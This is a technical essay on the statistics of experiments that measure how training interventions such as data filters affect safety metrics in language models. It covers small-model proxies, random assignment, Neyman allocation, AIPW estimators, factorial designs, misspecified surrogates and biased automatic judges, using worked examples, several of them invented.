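In an invented example of applying a cost-aware rule to this model, a developer wants to measure the effect of a filter in large models. Before any runs, the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points in both small and large models, and the two effects have a correlation of 0.8. Each experiment is a pair of runs, one with the filter and one without. The noise in each run has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a pair measures the effect with a noise variance of 50. A large pair costs 20 times as much as a small one.

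The first large pair would reduce the variance of the large-model effect by 100²/150 = 66.7, or 3.3 per unit of budget. The first small pair would reduce it by (0.8 × 100)²/150 = 42.7 and use one unit. The rule therefore starts with small pairs, but their gains fall quickly. After four small pairs, another would reduce the variance by 1.29 per unit, and a large pair would reduce it by 1.00 per unit. After five, the reductions would be 0.90 and 0.95, so the rule switches to a large pair.

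| Plan | Cost (units) | Remaining standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 small pairs | 20 | 6.1 |
| 1 large pair | 20 | 5.8 |
| 25 small pairs | 25 | 6.1 |
| 5 small pairs, then 1 large pair | 25 | 4.8 |

Adding more small pairs cannot bring the standard deviation below 6 points, because that much uncertainty comes from the part of the effect that small models do not share. Splitting the budget between large and small models gives a lower standard deviation than spending the same amount on small models alone.

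The plan depends heavily on the assumed correlation. In this example, the first small pair is a better use of the budget than a large one whenever the squared correlation exceeds the ratio of their costs, 1/20, so a correlation of 0.23 is enough. The rule will therefore start with small runs even if they are weak proxies. Small runs alone cannot show that the correlation is lower than assumed, so a developer has to test several interventions or contexts at both scales to estimate it.

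The formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues is a more cautious way to combine scales when the goal is an average over many contexts. The developer makes a small pair in every sampled context and a large pair in a random subset, then uses the subset to correct the average from the small pairs. The estimate is unbiased even if the small models are misleading. With the figures above and the best scaling of the small results, the developer would make large pairs in about 35% of contexts and need a budget only 7% smaller than with large pairs alone. The saving is small because single pairs are noisy, so a small pair predicts a large pair poorly even when the true effects have a correlation of 0.8.

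### Why agreement on loss is not enough

Khaddaj and colleagues measured loss in their comparisons of language models, and the other two proxy studies added standard tests of ability, such as common-sense questions. None of the three measured refusals or harmful responses, and their largest models had about 1 billion parameters.

Developers usually measure safety outcomes, unlike loss, after fine-tuning, which can change the effect of an earlier intervention, as it did for the filter in *Alignment Pretraining*. Small models may also be unable to show the behaviour at all, as with the dangerous knowledge that Rathi and Radford could not test directly. The filtering effects they measured grew with model size, so an estimate from small models would have been too low for larger ones.

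Noise makes it hard to check whether recipes have similar effects at small and large scales. The correlation between single runs at two scales equals the true correlation multiplied by √(q_small × q_large), where q is the share of variance at each scale that comes from real differences between recipes. That share was about 49% in the 150-model experiment. If it were the same at both scales, single runs would have a correlation of only about 0.49 even if the recipes' effects matched perfectly. Raising that maximum to 0.9 would take about ten pretraining runs per recipe at each scale. A developer who finds a weak correlation with fewer runs cannot tell whether the small models are poor proxies or the measurements are too noisy.

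## When is random assignment or a fixed design better?

An active method estimates the average effect from a surrogate model's predictions, and a few dozen noisy runs are rarely enough to check whether those predictions are good. With random assignment or a fixed design, the estimate relies instead on how the experimenter chose the runs, which is known exactly.

### What random choice guarantees

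Suppose a developer draws each run's context x at random, using the target population's weights w(x), and tosses a coin to decide whether that run gets a filter. The expected outcome is Σ w(x) E[Y(1) | x] for a filtered run and Σ w(x) E[Y(0) | x] for an unfiltered one, and the difference is the average effect τ. The difference between the two groups' means is therefore an unbiased estimate of τ, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment the estimates would average τ. This holds for any number of runs, provided each group has at least one, and however irregularly outcomes vary with model size. A single estimate can still be far off, but the developer can estimate roughly how far from the spread of results within each group.

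Random assignment also protects against changes during the study. Forty pretraining runs could take months, and the laboratory may update its software or its judge meanwhile. If most of the filtered runs came after an update, a surrogate fitted without the date as a feature would mix the update's effect into its estimate of the filter's effect. *Sigmoid-FTRL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which potential outcomes may drift in almost any way and only the assignment is random. Random assignment is enough to make the estimate unbiased in these experiments.

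### Pairing arms on the same base model

For a fine-tuning intervention, the developer can train both arms from the same base model. The difference within pair j is

D = τ + G + F₁ − F₀,

where F₁ and F₀ are the errors from the two fine-tuning seeds. The base model's own contribution, B, has cancelled. G is the amount by which the intervention's effect on this base model differs from its average effect. It appears only in the arm with the intervention, so pairing can't remove it.

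The table compares three ways to train ten models with an intervention and ten without. It uses the 150-model experiment's standard deviations of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds. The 3 points in the last column are invented.

| Design | Standard error if the effect is the same on every base model | Standard error if it varies by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
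| A different base model for each of the 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Ten base models, with both arms on each | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| One base model, ten seeds per arm | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Pairs on ten base models are the best choice in both columns. The design with one base model is risky because all ten seeds share the same G, so their spread doesn't reveal it and the data look equally precise either way.

An intervention in pretraining leaves no base model to share, and using the same seed for both arms is a poor substitute.

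### How many runs each arm should get

With n₁ filtered and n₀ unfiltered runs, the difference in means has variance σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀. One more filtered run lowers the first term by about σ₁²/n₁², and one more unfiltered run lowers the second by about σ₀²/n₀². At the best split these gains are equal, since otherwise moving a run to the other arm would help. Hence

n₁/n₀ = σ₁/σ₀.

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It gives each arm runs in proportion to its standard deviation. With n runs in total, the variance becomes (σ₁ + σ₀)²/n.

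In the earlier example with 40 runs, the unfiltered arm was three times as noisy as the filtered one, so this rule assigns 30 runs to the unfiltered arm and 10 to the filtered arm. The variance is then 20% lower than with an even split. If the standard deviations are 15 and 5 points, the standard error falls only from 3.5 to 3.2 points. An even split would need 50 runs to match that.

Most gains would be smaller. Yamin (2026) calculates in *When and How to Pilot* that an even split gives 11% more variance than the best split when one group's standard deviation is double the other's, and 4% more when it is 50% larger. The excess never exceeds 100%. Safety scores could plausibly have very unequal noise when an intervention cuts the rate of harmful behaviour from about 50% to 5%, because rates near zero vary less, but a 45-point effect hardly needs a more precise estimate.

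The developer also has to estimate the standard deviations, usually from a pilot (a small first round of runs). Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that treating pilot estimates as exact is worse than an even split unless the true standard deviations differ enough. With normally distributed outcomes and ten pilot runs per arm, the larger has to be at least 1.43 times the smaller. Their formula puts this threshold at 1.8 with five pilot runs per arm and 2.8 with three. In the 40-run example the true ratio is 3, so using a pilot with three runs per arm would lower the expected variance by only about 3% relative to an even split, instead of the 20% possible if the standard deviations were known exactly. Skewed outcomes raise the threshold.

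The possible loss has no upper limit. If an arm's three pilot runs all gave no misaligned answers, their estimated standard deviation would be zero and Neyman's formula would give that arm no more runs. In simulations based on four field experiments, Yamin found that such failures made the average loss infinite in six of nine settings with a pilot of 30. Yamin's more cautious rule computes a confidence interval for each arm's standard deviation and uses the midpoints in Neyman's formula. Wide intervals have similar midpoints, so the split stays near even until the pilot is informative. In the same simulations, the rule's average loss never exceeded that of an even split by more than 0.09 percentage points.

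Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) units, which is 12 when n is 40. This figure is accurate only up to a constant factor, and a pilot with six runs per arm would seldom justify an uneven split in the remaining runs.

### Correcting a surrogate with known probabilities

Random assignment doesn't rule out a surrogate. The augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator, or AIPW, starts from the surrogate's predicted average effect and corrects it with the prediction errors of runs that the experimenter chose at random. Let p(x) be the probability of choosing context x for a run, e(x) the probability of then applying the intervention, and m₁ and m₀ the surrogate's predictions from earlier runs only. A run in context x with outcome y contributes

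- with the intervention: predicted average effect + [w(x)/p(x)] × (y − m₁(x))/e(x);
- without it: predicted average effect − [w(x)/p(x)] × (y − m₀(x))/(1 − e(x)).

The final estimate is the mean of these contributions. Dividing by the probabilities makes up for configurations that the experimenter rarely picks.

Suppose there is only one context, where 20% of responses are harmful with a filter and 30% without it. The surrogate wrongly predicts 24% and 28%, and a coin toss decides whether each run gets the filter. The table ignores run-to-run noise.

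| Estimator | From a filtered run | From an unfiltered run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Probabilities alone | 20/0.5 = +40 | −30/0.5 = −60 | −10 |
| AIPW | −4 + (20 − 24)/0.5 = −12 | −4 − (30 − 28)/0.5 = −8 | −10 |

The surrogate's error cancels out in the average whatever the surrogate predicts, so a poor surrogate only makes the contributions more variable. The estimator in the second row, which uses no surrogate, is also unbiased, but its contributions have a standard deviation of 50 points, so 20 runs would give a standard error of about 11 points.

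Chen and colleagues prove that AIPW is unbiased at any sample size if every assignment probability is strictly between 0 and 1. An acquisition rule that always trains the highest-scoring candidate breaks this condition, because every other candidate has a probability of zero. *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs* (Zhang and van der Laan, 2025) requires only that each arm's probability in each context be above zero when averaged over the whole experiment. A laboratory could then make several filtered runs in succession, but the paper's guarantees are for large samples.

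### Choosing contexts at random, but not equally often

Neyman allocation takes the contexts as given. Kato, Oga and colleagues (2024), in *Active Adaptive Experimental Design for Treatment Effect Estimation with Covariate Choice*, also optimise how often each context comes up. Within a context they split runs by Neyman's rule, and they choose contexts with probability

p(x) ∝ w(x) [σ₁(x) + σ₀(x)],

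so noisy contexts get more runs than their weight alone would give them.

Suppose small and large models have equal weight, and the standard deviation of results in each arm is 2 points for small models and 6 points for large ones. Adding the two arms gives 4 for small models and 12 for large ones, so a quarter of the runs should use small models and three quarters large ones. With accurate predictions in the AIPW estimator, this lowers the variance from 80/n under an equal split to 64/n. For 40 runs, the standard error falls from 1.4 to 1.3 points. This allocation assumes that all runs cost the same. If costs differ, each sum should be divided by the square root of the cost per run, so most runs should use small models if a large run costs 20 times as much.

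Unlike the acquisition rules described earlier, this method does not skip contexts for being similar to ones already measured. It uses the surrogate to estimate noise and reduce variance, and incorrect outcome predictions do not bias the result. In simulations with 2,000 rounds, it had lower errors than random assignment and a method that optimised only the split between arms. However, it has to estimate how noise varies with context, which is possible with 2,000 results but not with 20.

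### Do guarantees for long experiments matter with 20 runs?

Theorists have recently studied how quickly experimenters can learn the best allocation during an adaptive experiment. They measure this with Neyman regret, which is how much the adaptive experiment's variance exceeds that of the best fixed design, which experimenters could choose only with hindsight.

*Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (Noarov, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) improved the guarantee for estimates that use only the assignment probabilities. Relative to the variance, the excess shrinks roughly as log(T)/T for T units, compared with about 1/√T for the earlier method. The result requires bounded outcomes that are never close to zero in both arms, so it would not cover a model that rarely misbehaves with or without the intervention. For AIPW with d features, Chen and colleagues prove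 that the excess shrinks as √(d/T), and that no method can improve on 1/√T under their assumptions, which allow drift. They also cite 2025 results by other researchers that show a rate of log(T)/T when the units are independent draws from one population.

These rates are of little use for predicting how well a design will perform with 20 runs. With five features, √(d/T) is 0.5 for 20 runs and 0.05 for 2,000, and an unspecified constant multiplies both. In simulations based on a microfinance experiment, Chen and colleagues' confidence intervals were reliable only above about 1,000 people. Using three informative features gave a lower variance than using all twelve until the sample reached about 2,500. Noarov and colleagues ran tests with about 15,000 and 50,000 units, and convergence was slow when the outcomes were noisy.

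The possible saving is also small. With 20 runs and one arm twice as noisy as the other, knowing the noise levels exactly would save about two runs. Random assignment with known probabilities is enough to guarantee an unbiased estimate, even with so few runs.

Laboratories that can afford hundreds of cheap fine-tuning runs have more to gain from an adaptive design, and they don't need to update it after every run. The design in *Optimal Adaptive Experimental Design for Estimating Treatment Effect* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2024) comes close to the best possible accuracy with two or three updates. Updating only after large batches also makes the design less sensitive to a single early outlier.

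### Factorial designs

A factorial design varies several interventions at once, so that every run helps to measure all of them. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a language model with about 51 million parameters, each of which could be on or off:

- G, a gate on the output of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate tokens to one another;
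- M, the optimiser Muon, an algorithm for updating the weights;
- S, extra normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers;
- E, expert layers, which use only some of their weights for each token;
- H, a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a cheaper mechanism.

Five on/off switches have 32 combinations. Sengupta trained the 16 with an odd number of switches on, using two seeds for each, and measured loss. Each switch is on in half of the 32 runs, so its average effect can be estimated by comparing those 16 runs with the other 16. The standard error is 0.35σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Testing one change at a time against a baseline would divide the 32 runs among six configurations and raise the standard error to about 0.61σ.

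The design separates the five single effects and the ten two-switch interactions, in which one switch changes the effect of another. But it can't distinguish each single effect from the joint interaction of the other four switches, or each two-switch interaction from the joint interaction of the other three, a problem statisticians call aliasing. For example, every setting of the other four switches appears either with G on or with G off, never with both. A difference between runs with G on and runs with G off could therefore come from G or from the settings that accompany it. More seeds would only repeat the same 16 combinations, so resolving the ambiguity would require running some of the other 16.

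Expert layers lowered loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the extra normalisation by 0.019. The gate had almost no effect on average (+0.002), although adding it alone to the baseline lowered loss by 0.019 in a single comparison. Testing the gate only on the baseline would have been misleading about its value when combined with the other changes.

Running more seeds also changed the conclusions. With one seed per configuration, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, which gave 0.020, and only three effects stood out. Repeated runs with different seeds gave a noise estimate of 0.0036, and by that estimate the normalisation and several interactions stood out too.

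A developer could use the same plan with a data filter as one switch and four features of the context, such as small or large models, as the others. The filter's effect would then be an average over 16 equally weighted contexts. But safety scores are much noisier than loss. If they varied by 3.4 points between runs, as in the 150-model experiment, the standard error would be 1.2 points. After Sengupta's adjustment for 15 comparisons, an average effect would have to exceed about 4 points to be distinguishable from noise, and a feature of the context would have to change the filter's effect by about 8 points.

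Random choice can also replace the fixed list of combinations. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* that switching each treatment on with probability ½ is close to optimal for estimating interactions when there are many units. In 32 runs, though, the settings of two treatments will often be somewhat correlated by chance, which would partly mix their effects. Sengupta's 16 combinations balance the treatments exactly, so a fixed design is better at this scale.

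### The case for relying on a surrogate

Unbiased estimates can be too noisy to use when runs are few and contexts are many. Suppose a developer can afford 20 runs and wants to estimate a filter's average effect over 120 contexts. The effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across contexts, and repeated runs in the same context have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the developer draws ten contexts at random and does one filtered and one unfiltered run in each, the standard error is √((10² + 2 × 3.4²)/10), or 3.5 points. The 95% interval then extends almost 8 points either way, which is too wide to show whether a typical filter helps.

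If the effects mostly follow a trend in model size, a surrogate can learn the trend. If that left only 2 points of variation unexplained, the standard error could be as low as 1.6 points. The surrogate's estimate would then have a lower mean squared error unless its bias exceeded about 3 points. AIPW doesn't fully remove this advantage, because its surrogate has almost no data for the early runs.

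The argument depends on how much the effects vary. If their standard deviation is 3 points instead of 10, the estimate from the random pairs has a standard error of 1.8 points, so even a very good surrogate can't improve it much.

### Choosing a design and reserving some random runs

Random pairs or a factorial design are better when runs are noisy, when effects are similar across contexts, or when the developer can afford to sample the whole target population. They are also better when the result has to convince people who don't accept the surrogate's assumptions. An active design is more useful when effects vary strongly but predictably and replicates agree closely, or when the important contexts are so expensive that a random sample would use up the budget. If the developer can afford a hundred or more runs, choosing them at random and using a surrogate in the analysis can give much of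 the precision of an active design without its bias.

A hybrid suits the cases in between. Out of 40 runs, for example, a developer could choose 28 actively and reserve 12 for six random pairs:

1. Before the study, draw six contexts at random using the target population's weights.
2. Train a model with and without the intervention in each one, and keep the results out of both the surrogate and the acquisition rule.
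3. Choose the other 28 runs actively and fit the surrogate to them.
4. Compare the effects it predicts for the six reserved contexts with the measured effects, and add the average difference to its estimate.

The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong. With the noise assumed above and 2 points of unexplained variation, its standard error is about 2.1 points. If the reserve is used to check the surrogate, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 6 points, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a bias of 3 points. A developer who drops the correction because the check found no bias could still be wrong by several points, so it is safer to decide beforehand which estimate will be the main result.

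Mixing random choice into every step is no more precise. If a quarter of the runs are random draws and the rest follow the acquisition rule, AIPW gives a random run's prediction error four times the weight it would have in a fully random experiment. Nearly all of the correction then comes from the random quarter, and the other runs mainly improve the surrogate.

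## What happens when the statistical model is wrong?

An active method uses its surrogate model first to choose the runs and then to estimate an average effect from their results. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of the field, explains that any method for optimising a design needs an assumed model to predict what candidate experiments would show. The model is misspecified if it doesn't match how outcomes arise. Misspecification distorts only the analysis in a fixed design, but in an active design it can also lead the experimenter to avoid the runs that would reveal the mistake.

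### A filter with a threshold

Suppose a developer can set a filter to remove any share u of the documents on some topic. Suppose also that the filter has no effect when u is below 80%, and cuts the rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points when u is 80% or more. The target population gives equal weight to every value of u from 0% to 100%, so the true average effect is 0.2 × (−20) = −4 percentage points.

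The developer's surrogate assumes a straight line, rate = a + bu, so the effect at strength u is bu and the average effect is b/2. The estimate of a line's slope is most precise when half the runs are at each end, so the acquisition rule chooses only 0% and 100%. The rate is 20 points lower at 100% than at 0%, which gives an average effect of −10 points. The table assumes that repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, as in the 150-model experiment.

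| Runs, half at each end | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | −12.4 to −7.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 | −11.5 to −8.5 |
| 80 | 0.4 | −10.7 to −9.3 |

More runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The results can't lead the method to try 50% removal, because in a linear model with normal noise, the information in a design does not depend on the unknown coefficients, as Huan and colleagues note. The fit also looks perfect, because a line can pass through any two points.

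Choosing strengths at random fixes only part of the problem. Suppose the developer makes half the runs without the filter and draws a random strength for each of the others. The plain difference between the two groups is −4 on average, but a line fitted to the same runs gives about −6.2 because it has the wrong shape. With 20 runs, the plain difference has a standard error of about 3 points, because the number of strengths above 80% varies by chance. Making two filtered runs at each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, instead of drawing strengths at random, lowers the standard error to 1.5 points and keeps the expected difference at −4.

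### Active choice against random choice in simulations

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated experiments where the true curve was quadratic. They fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, and ran 1,000 experiments of 100 observations for each. With the quadratic and the cubic, adaptive choice reduced prediction error faster than random choice, and both reached the same final level. With the straight line, adaptive choice ended up worse than random. A model that was too flexible was much less harmful than one that was too simple, at least with 100 observations.

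The damage grew with the distance between the true curve and the best line, even though the adaptive method could not respond to the outcomes. Sloman and colleagues also simulated people choosing between gambles, where earlier answers do affect the next question. Choosing questions adaptively was again worse than choosing them at random when the researchers fitted the wrong theory of how people decide.

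Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the prediction error into three parts. Let f* be the true curve, f̄ the closest curve that the model can produce, and f̂ the fitted curve. Averaged over the target population,

E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The first term is the error that would remain however much data we collected, unless we changed the model. The second comes from fitting the model to the wrong runs or to too few. The third is positive if these two errors tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to cancel. In the filter example, the line through the two ends has a mean squared error of 69 squared points. The best line would have an error of 33, which is the first term. The second term is the other 36, which comes from putting every run at the ends. The third term is zero.

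### Spreading the runs

Tang and colleagues propose an acquisition rule, R-IDeA, that multiplies three scores for each candidate. The first is the usual expected information gain. The second measures how much closer the candidate would bring the chosen runs to the target population. The third is higher for candidates where the unavoidable error and the fitting error add to each other, because reducing the fitting error helps most there. Since the true curve is unknown, R-IDeA uses a second model to look for these candidates, trained to fit the data while making different predictions from the first.

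One test, similar to the filter example, fitted a line to ten observations of a quadratic curve. Standard active design did worse than random choice. Adding the second score did better than both, and using all three scores did best. When the fitted model was correct, all the methods ended with similar errors, so using the extra scores lost little accuracy.

The drawback of R-IDeA is that the user has to tune how much weight the second and third scores get. With a low weight on matching the target, it did worse than random choice in two tests, one with a cubic curve and one on drug concentrations. The third score also needs a cut-off, which worked best at 0.5 in one test and at 10 in another. Tang and colleagues could compare settings because they knew the true curves, but a developer does not know them.

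The theoretical argument for the third score also has a gap. It relies on the claim that a large disagreement between the fitted curve and the best one shows where the errors add up, but such a disagreement can equally occur where the errors have opposite signs. The support for this score therefore comes from the experiments.

Better predictions don't guarantee a better estimate of the average effect. In the filter example, a line fitted to runs spread evenly from 0% to 100% has the smallest prediction error of any line. But it overestimates the unfiltered rate by 5.6 points, so the estimated average effect is −9.6, hardly better than −10.

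### Giving each result less weight

Other remedies make the analysis more cautious. Sloman and colleagues found that assuming ten times the true noise removed the disadvantage of adaptive choice in their linear tests. The improvement was nearly the same when they repeated the analysis with the original choice of observations, so it came from wider predictions rather than better choices. Wider predictions help because their error score penalises confident mistakes.

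In the filter example, assuming ten times the noise would leave the estimate at −10 if the prior has little influence. With 20 runs, the interval would widen to about −25 to +5. That interval would include the truth but be too wide to be useful, and matching the original precision would take 100 times as many runs.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive a similar correction from a game in which an adversary may change the assumed model within a fixed limit. The experimenter picks the design that performs best under the adversary's worst change. The solution raises the likelihood, which measures how well each parameter value explains the data, to a power α between 0 and 1. For normally distributed results, this is the same as dividing the noise variance by α. In the filter example, α would have to fall to about 0.06 before the interval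 from 20 runs reached the true value. At that α, the same stated precision would require 16 times as many runs.

One test resembles a safety evaluation. The analysis assumed binomial counts in two groups, but the true counts varied more than that, as they do when models trained with the same recipe differ. Standard intervals contained the true rates much less often than they should have, and a smaller α improved this. The root mean square error fell from 0.106 with the standard method to 0.071 with the best α tested. Random allocation with a suitable α reached 0.090, so much of the gain came from the cautious analysis. The simulation drew the true rates from the prior that the analysis assumed, which favours any method that relies more on its prior.

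The robust rule can also choose designs that are useless for comparing two arms. In a version with 100 participants, it put all of them in one arm whenever α was about 0.15 or less. The rule was meant to learn the two rates, not the difference between them, but a developer who used it would have no data on the other arm. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case designs can be too conservative, and leave open how to adjust α as results arrive.

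In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) propose generalised Bayesian design, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function. Their preferred loss gives less weight to results far from the prediction, which protects against corrupted data, such as the score from an evaluation that crashed halfway. In a drug-concentration problem with five measurements, this method often did best when there were outliers or the noise model was wrong. It did worse than the standard method when the model was correct, because it learned more slowly. It also needs a learning rate, which sets how strongly the data affect the estimate, and few methods exist for choosing one before data arrive.

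Barlas and colleagues tested outliers and wrong noise models, but not a curve of the wrong shape. Their remedy, a loss that discounts outliers, could make things worse if the filter works only above a threshold. If the threshold is at 80% strength and the filtered runs are spread evenly over the strengths, four in five of them show no effect. The runs above 80% then look like outliers, so the loss would discount the only runs in which the filter works.

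### Late pretraining data that nobody recorded

A surrogate can also be wrong because it lacks a feature that changes the effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* provides a clear example. Its two branches differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were ordinary web text for one and text about safety for the other. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the two were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

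The researchers then trained both branches on the same pairs of better and worse responses. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task also reduced refusals more in the web branch (16.9 points) than in the safety branch (6.1 points), although both learned the task equally well.

If a developer records only model size, base model family and refusal rate before the extra training, these two branches have the same context. Suppose the developer measures the effect only on the web branch, where the three seeds give an estimate of −32.2 points with a standard error of about 0.5. If the target population contains both kinds of branch equally, the true average is −28.1, about nine standard errors away. Running more seeds on the web branch would not reveal this gap.

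Recording the proportions of the data isn't enough either. The researchers gave two further branches the same web and safety documents in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 21 points when the safety documents came last and 36 points when they came first.

The seeds cover only fine-tuning and later stages, so some of the difference between branches could be chance variation from pretraining, though a second model family showed a gap in the same direction. The gap also depends on the size of the final stage relative to earlier training. It was 9.1 points when the last 500 million tokens were about 1% of the earlier training, and 0.5 points when they were about 0.01%. Such a small window probably matters little at the end of a very long pretraining run, but final stages can be much larger. The midtraining in *Alignment Pretraining* was about 9% of all tokens.

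Developers should therefore include the content and order of the final pretraining stage among the features of a context. If they don't know these details, they can spread the runs across base models with different pretraining histories, so that the results at least include this variation.

### Judges that make different errors in each arm

A constant judge bias cancels between the arms. More realistically, a judge flags a share s of harmful responses and, by mistake, a share f of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is p, the measured rate is

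sp + f(1 − p).

If s and f are the same in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by s − f, so it looks smaller but keeps its direction. If the intervention changes s or f, the measured effect can be too large or have the wrong sign. In the invented example below, a filter makes harmful answers vaguer, so the judge catches fewer of them.

| Judge | Unfiltered rate | Filtered rate | Measured effect (points) |
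|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Adds 5 points to both arms | 35% | 25% | −10 |
| Catches 90% of harmful answers, flags 5% of harmless ones | 30.5% | 22% | −8.5 |
| The same, but catches only 70% in the filtered arm | 30.5% | 18% | −12.5 |

If the filter had no effect and the true rate was 20% in both arms, the developer would still measure an effect of −4 points with the last judge, however many runs they made. For such cases, Frauen and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis, which calculates the effect under a range of plausible judge errors. In the last row of the table, if the judge catches between 70% and 90% of harmful answers in the filtered arm, the true effect could be between −10 and about −15 points.

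Comparing two automatic judges provides a limited check on their accuracy. *Similar Models Learn Differently* counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A trained classifier agreed on 97% to 99% of responses, and the average gap between the branches was 8.2 points with the classifier and 9.3 with the phrases. The rate of false refusals also differed by less than a point between branches. However, two automatic judges can share a weakness that only human labels would reveal.

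### Noise estimated from a handful of runs

A surrogate with the right shape still gives intervals that are too narrow or too wide if its noise estimate is wrong. Suppose a developer estimates the noise from four runs of one configuration and the true standard deviation is 3.4 points. In 95% of cases, the estimate will be between 0.9 and 6.0 points. With an estimate of 0.9, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

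If the noise estimate is too low, repeats look less useful than they are, so the method may be slow to correct it. Starting from an estimate pooled over many earlier recipes makes this error less likely, if their noise is similar.

### Checks and what they can detect

The most general check uses randomly chosen runs that weren't used to fit the surrogate, as in the hybrid design. In the filter example, suppose the developer fits the line to 20 runs at the ends and reserves six filtered runs at random strengths. About 47% of such runs would fall outside the line's 95% prediction intervals, compared with 5% if the line were correct. The chance that at least two of the six fall outside is 87% with the wrong line and 3% with a correct one. This check can detect a wrong shape, and also a missing feature if the random runs include base models with different histories. Six runs would miss a much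 smaller error. The check also can't detect judge bias, because the same judge scores the reserved runs, or misbehaviour that appears only in response to a cue the test doesn't include.

Counting how many results fall inside their intervals only works as a check if the runs were chosen at random. Almost all of the 20 runs at the ends would fall inside their intervals even though the line is wrong. With random runs, the count can also reveal underestimated noise. If the developer assumed a standard deviation of 2 points when the true value was 3.4, only about 75% of the results would fall inside the 95% intervals. Where the misses fall, and in which direction, helps to distinguish the two causes. Underestimated noise produces misses in both directions across the whole range, while the wrong line produces misses mostly in the middle, where the rate it predicts is always too low.

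Refitting the surrogate with a second kernel requires no new training runs. Suppose the developer replaces the line with a Gaussian process that has a length scale of 0.2, a prior standard deviation of 10 points and a prior mean midway between the two observed rates. The estimate stays at about −10 points, but its standard error rises from 0.8 to 5.5 points, so the earlier precision came from assuming a line. Under the second kernel, the developer would learn more from a run at 50%, which would cut the variance of the average effect from 30 to about 10, than from another run at either end, which would reduce it by less than 0.1. Two kernels that agree can still both be wrong, particularly when they share the same incomplete list of features.

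Human labels can reveal differential judge bias only if they cover both arms, because the bias is a difference in the judge's errors between the arms. In the last row of the table, the judge's bias inflates the effect by 2.5 points. With 400 randomly chosen responses labelled per arm, the standard error of the estimated bias would be about 2 points. An 80% chance of detecting the bias would require roughly 2,000 per arm. The labelled responses should come from many runs, because the judge's errors may depend on how individual models respond.

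Fixing a stopping rule in advance prevents some false conclusions, although it doesn't by itself detect a wrong model. Suppose an intervention has no effect. A developer who tests for one at the 5% level after each of 20 equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 25% chance of a false positive. A rule that stops once the stated standard error is small enough tends to end the study early when the noise estimate is too low by chance. In the filter example, a target standard error of one point would end the study after 12 runs, with an estimate of −10. It is safer to fix the total number of runs beforehand and to do the random held-out runs regardless of the surrogate's stated precision.
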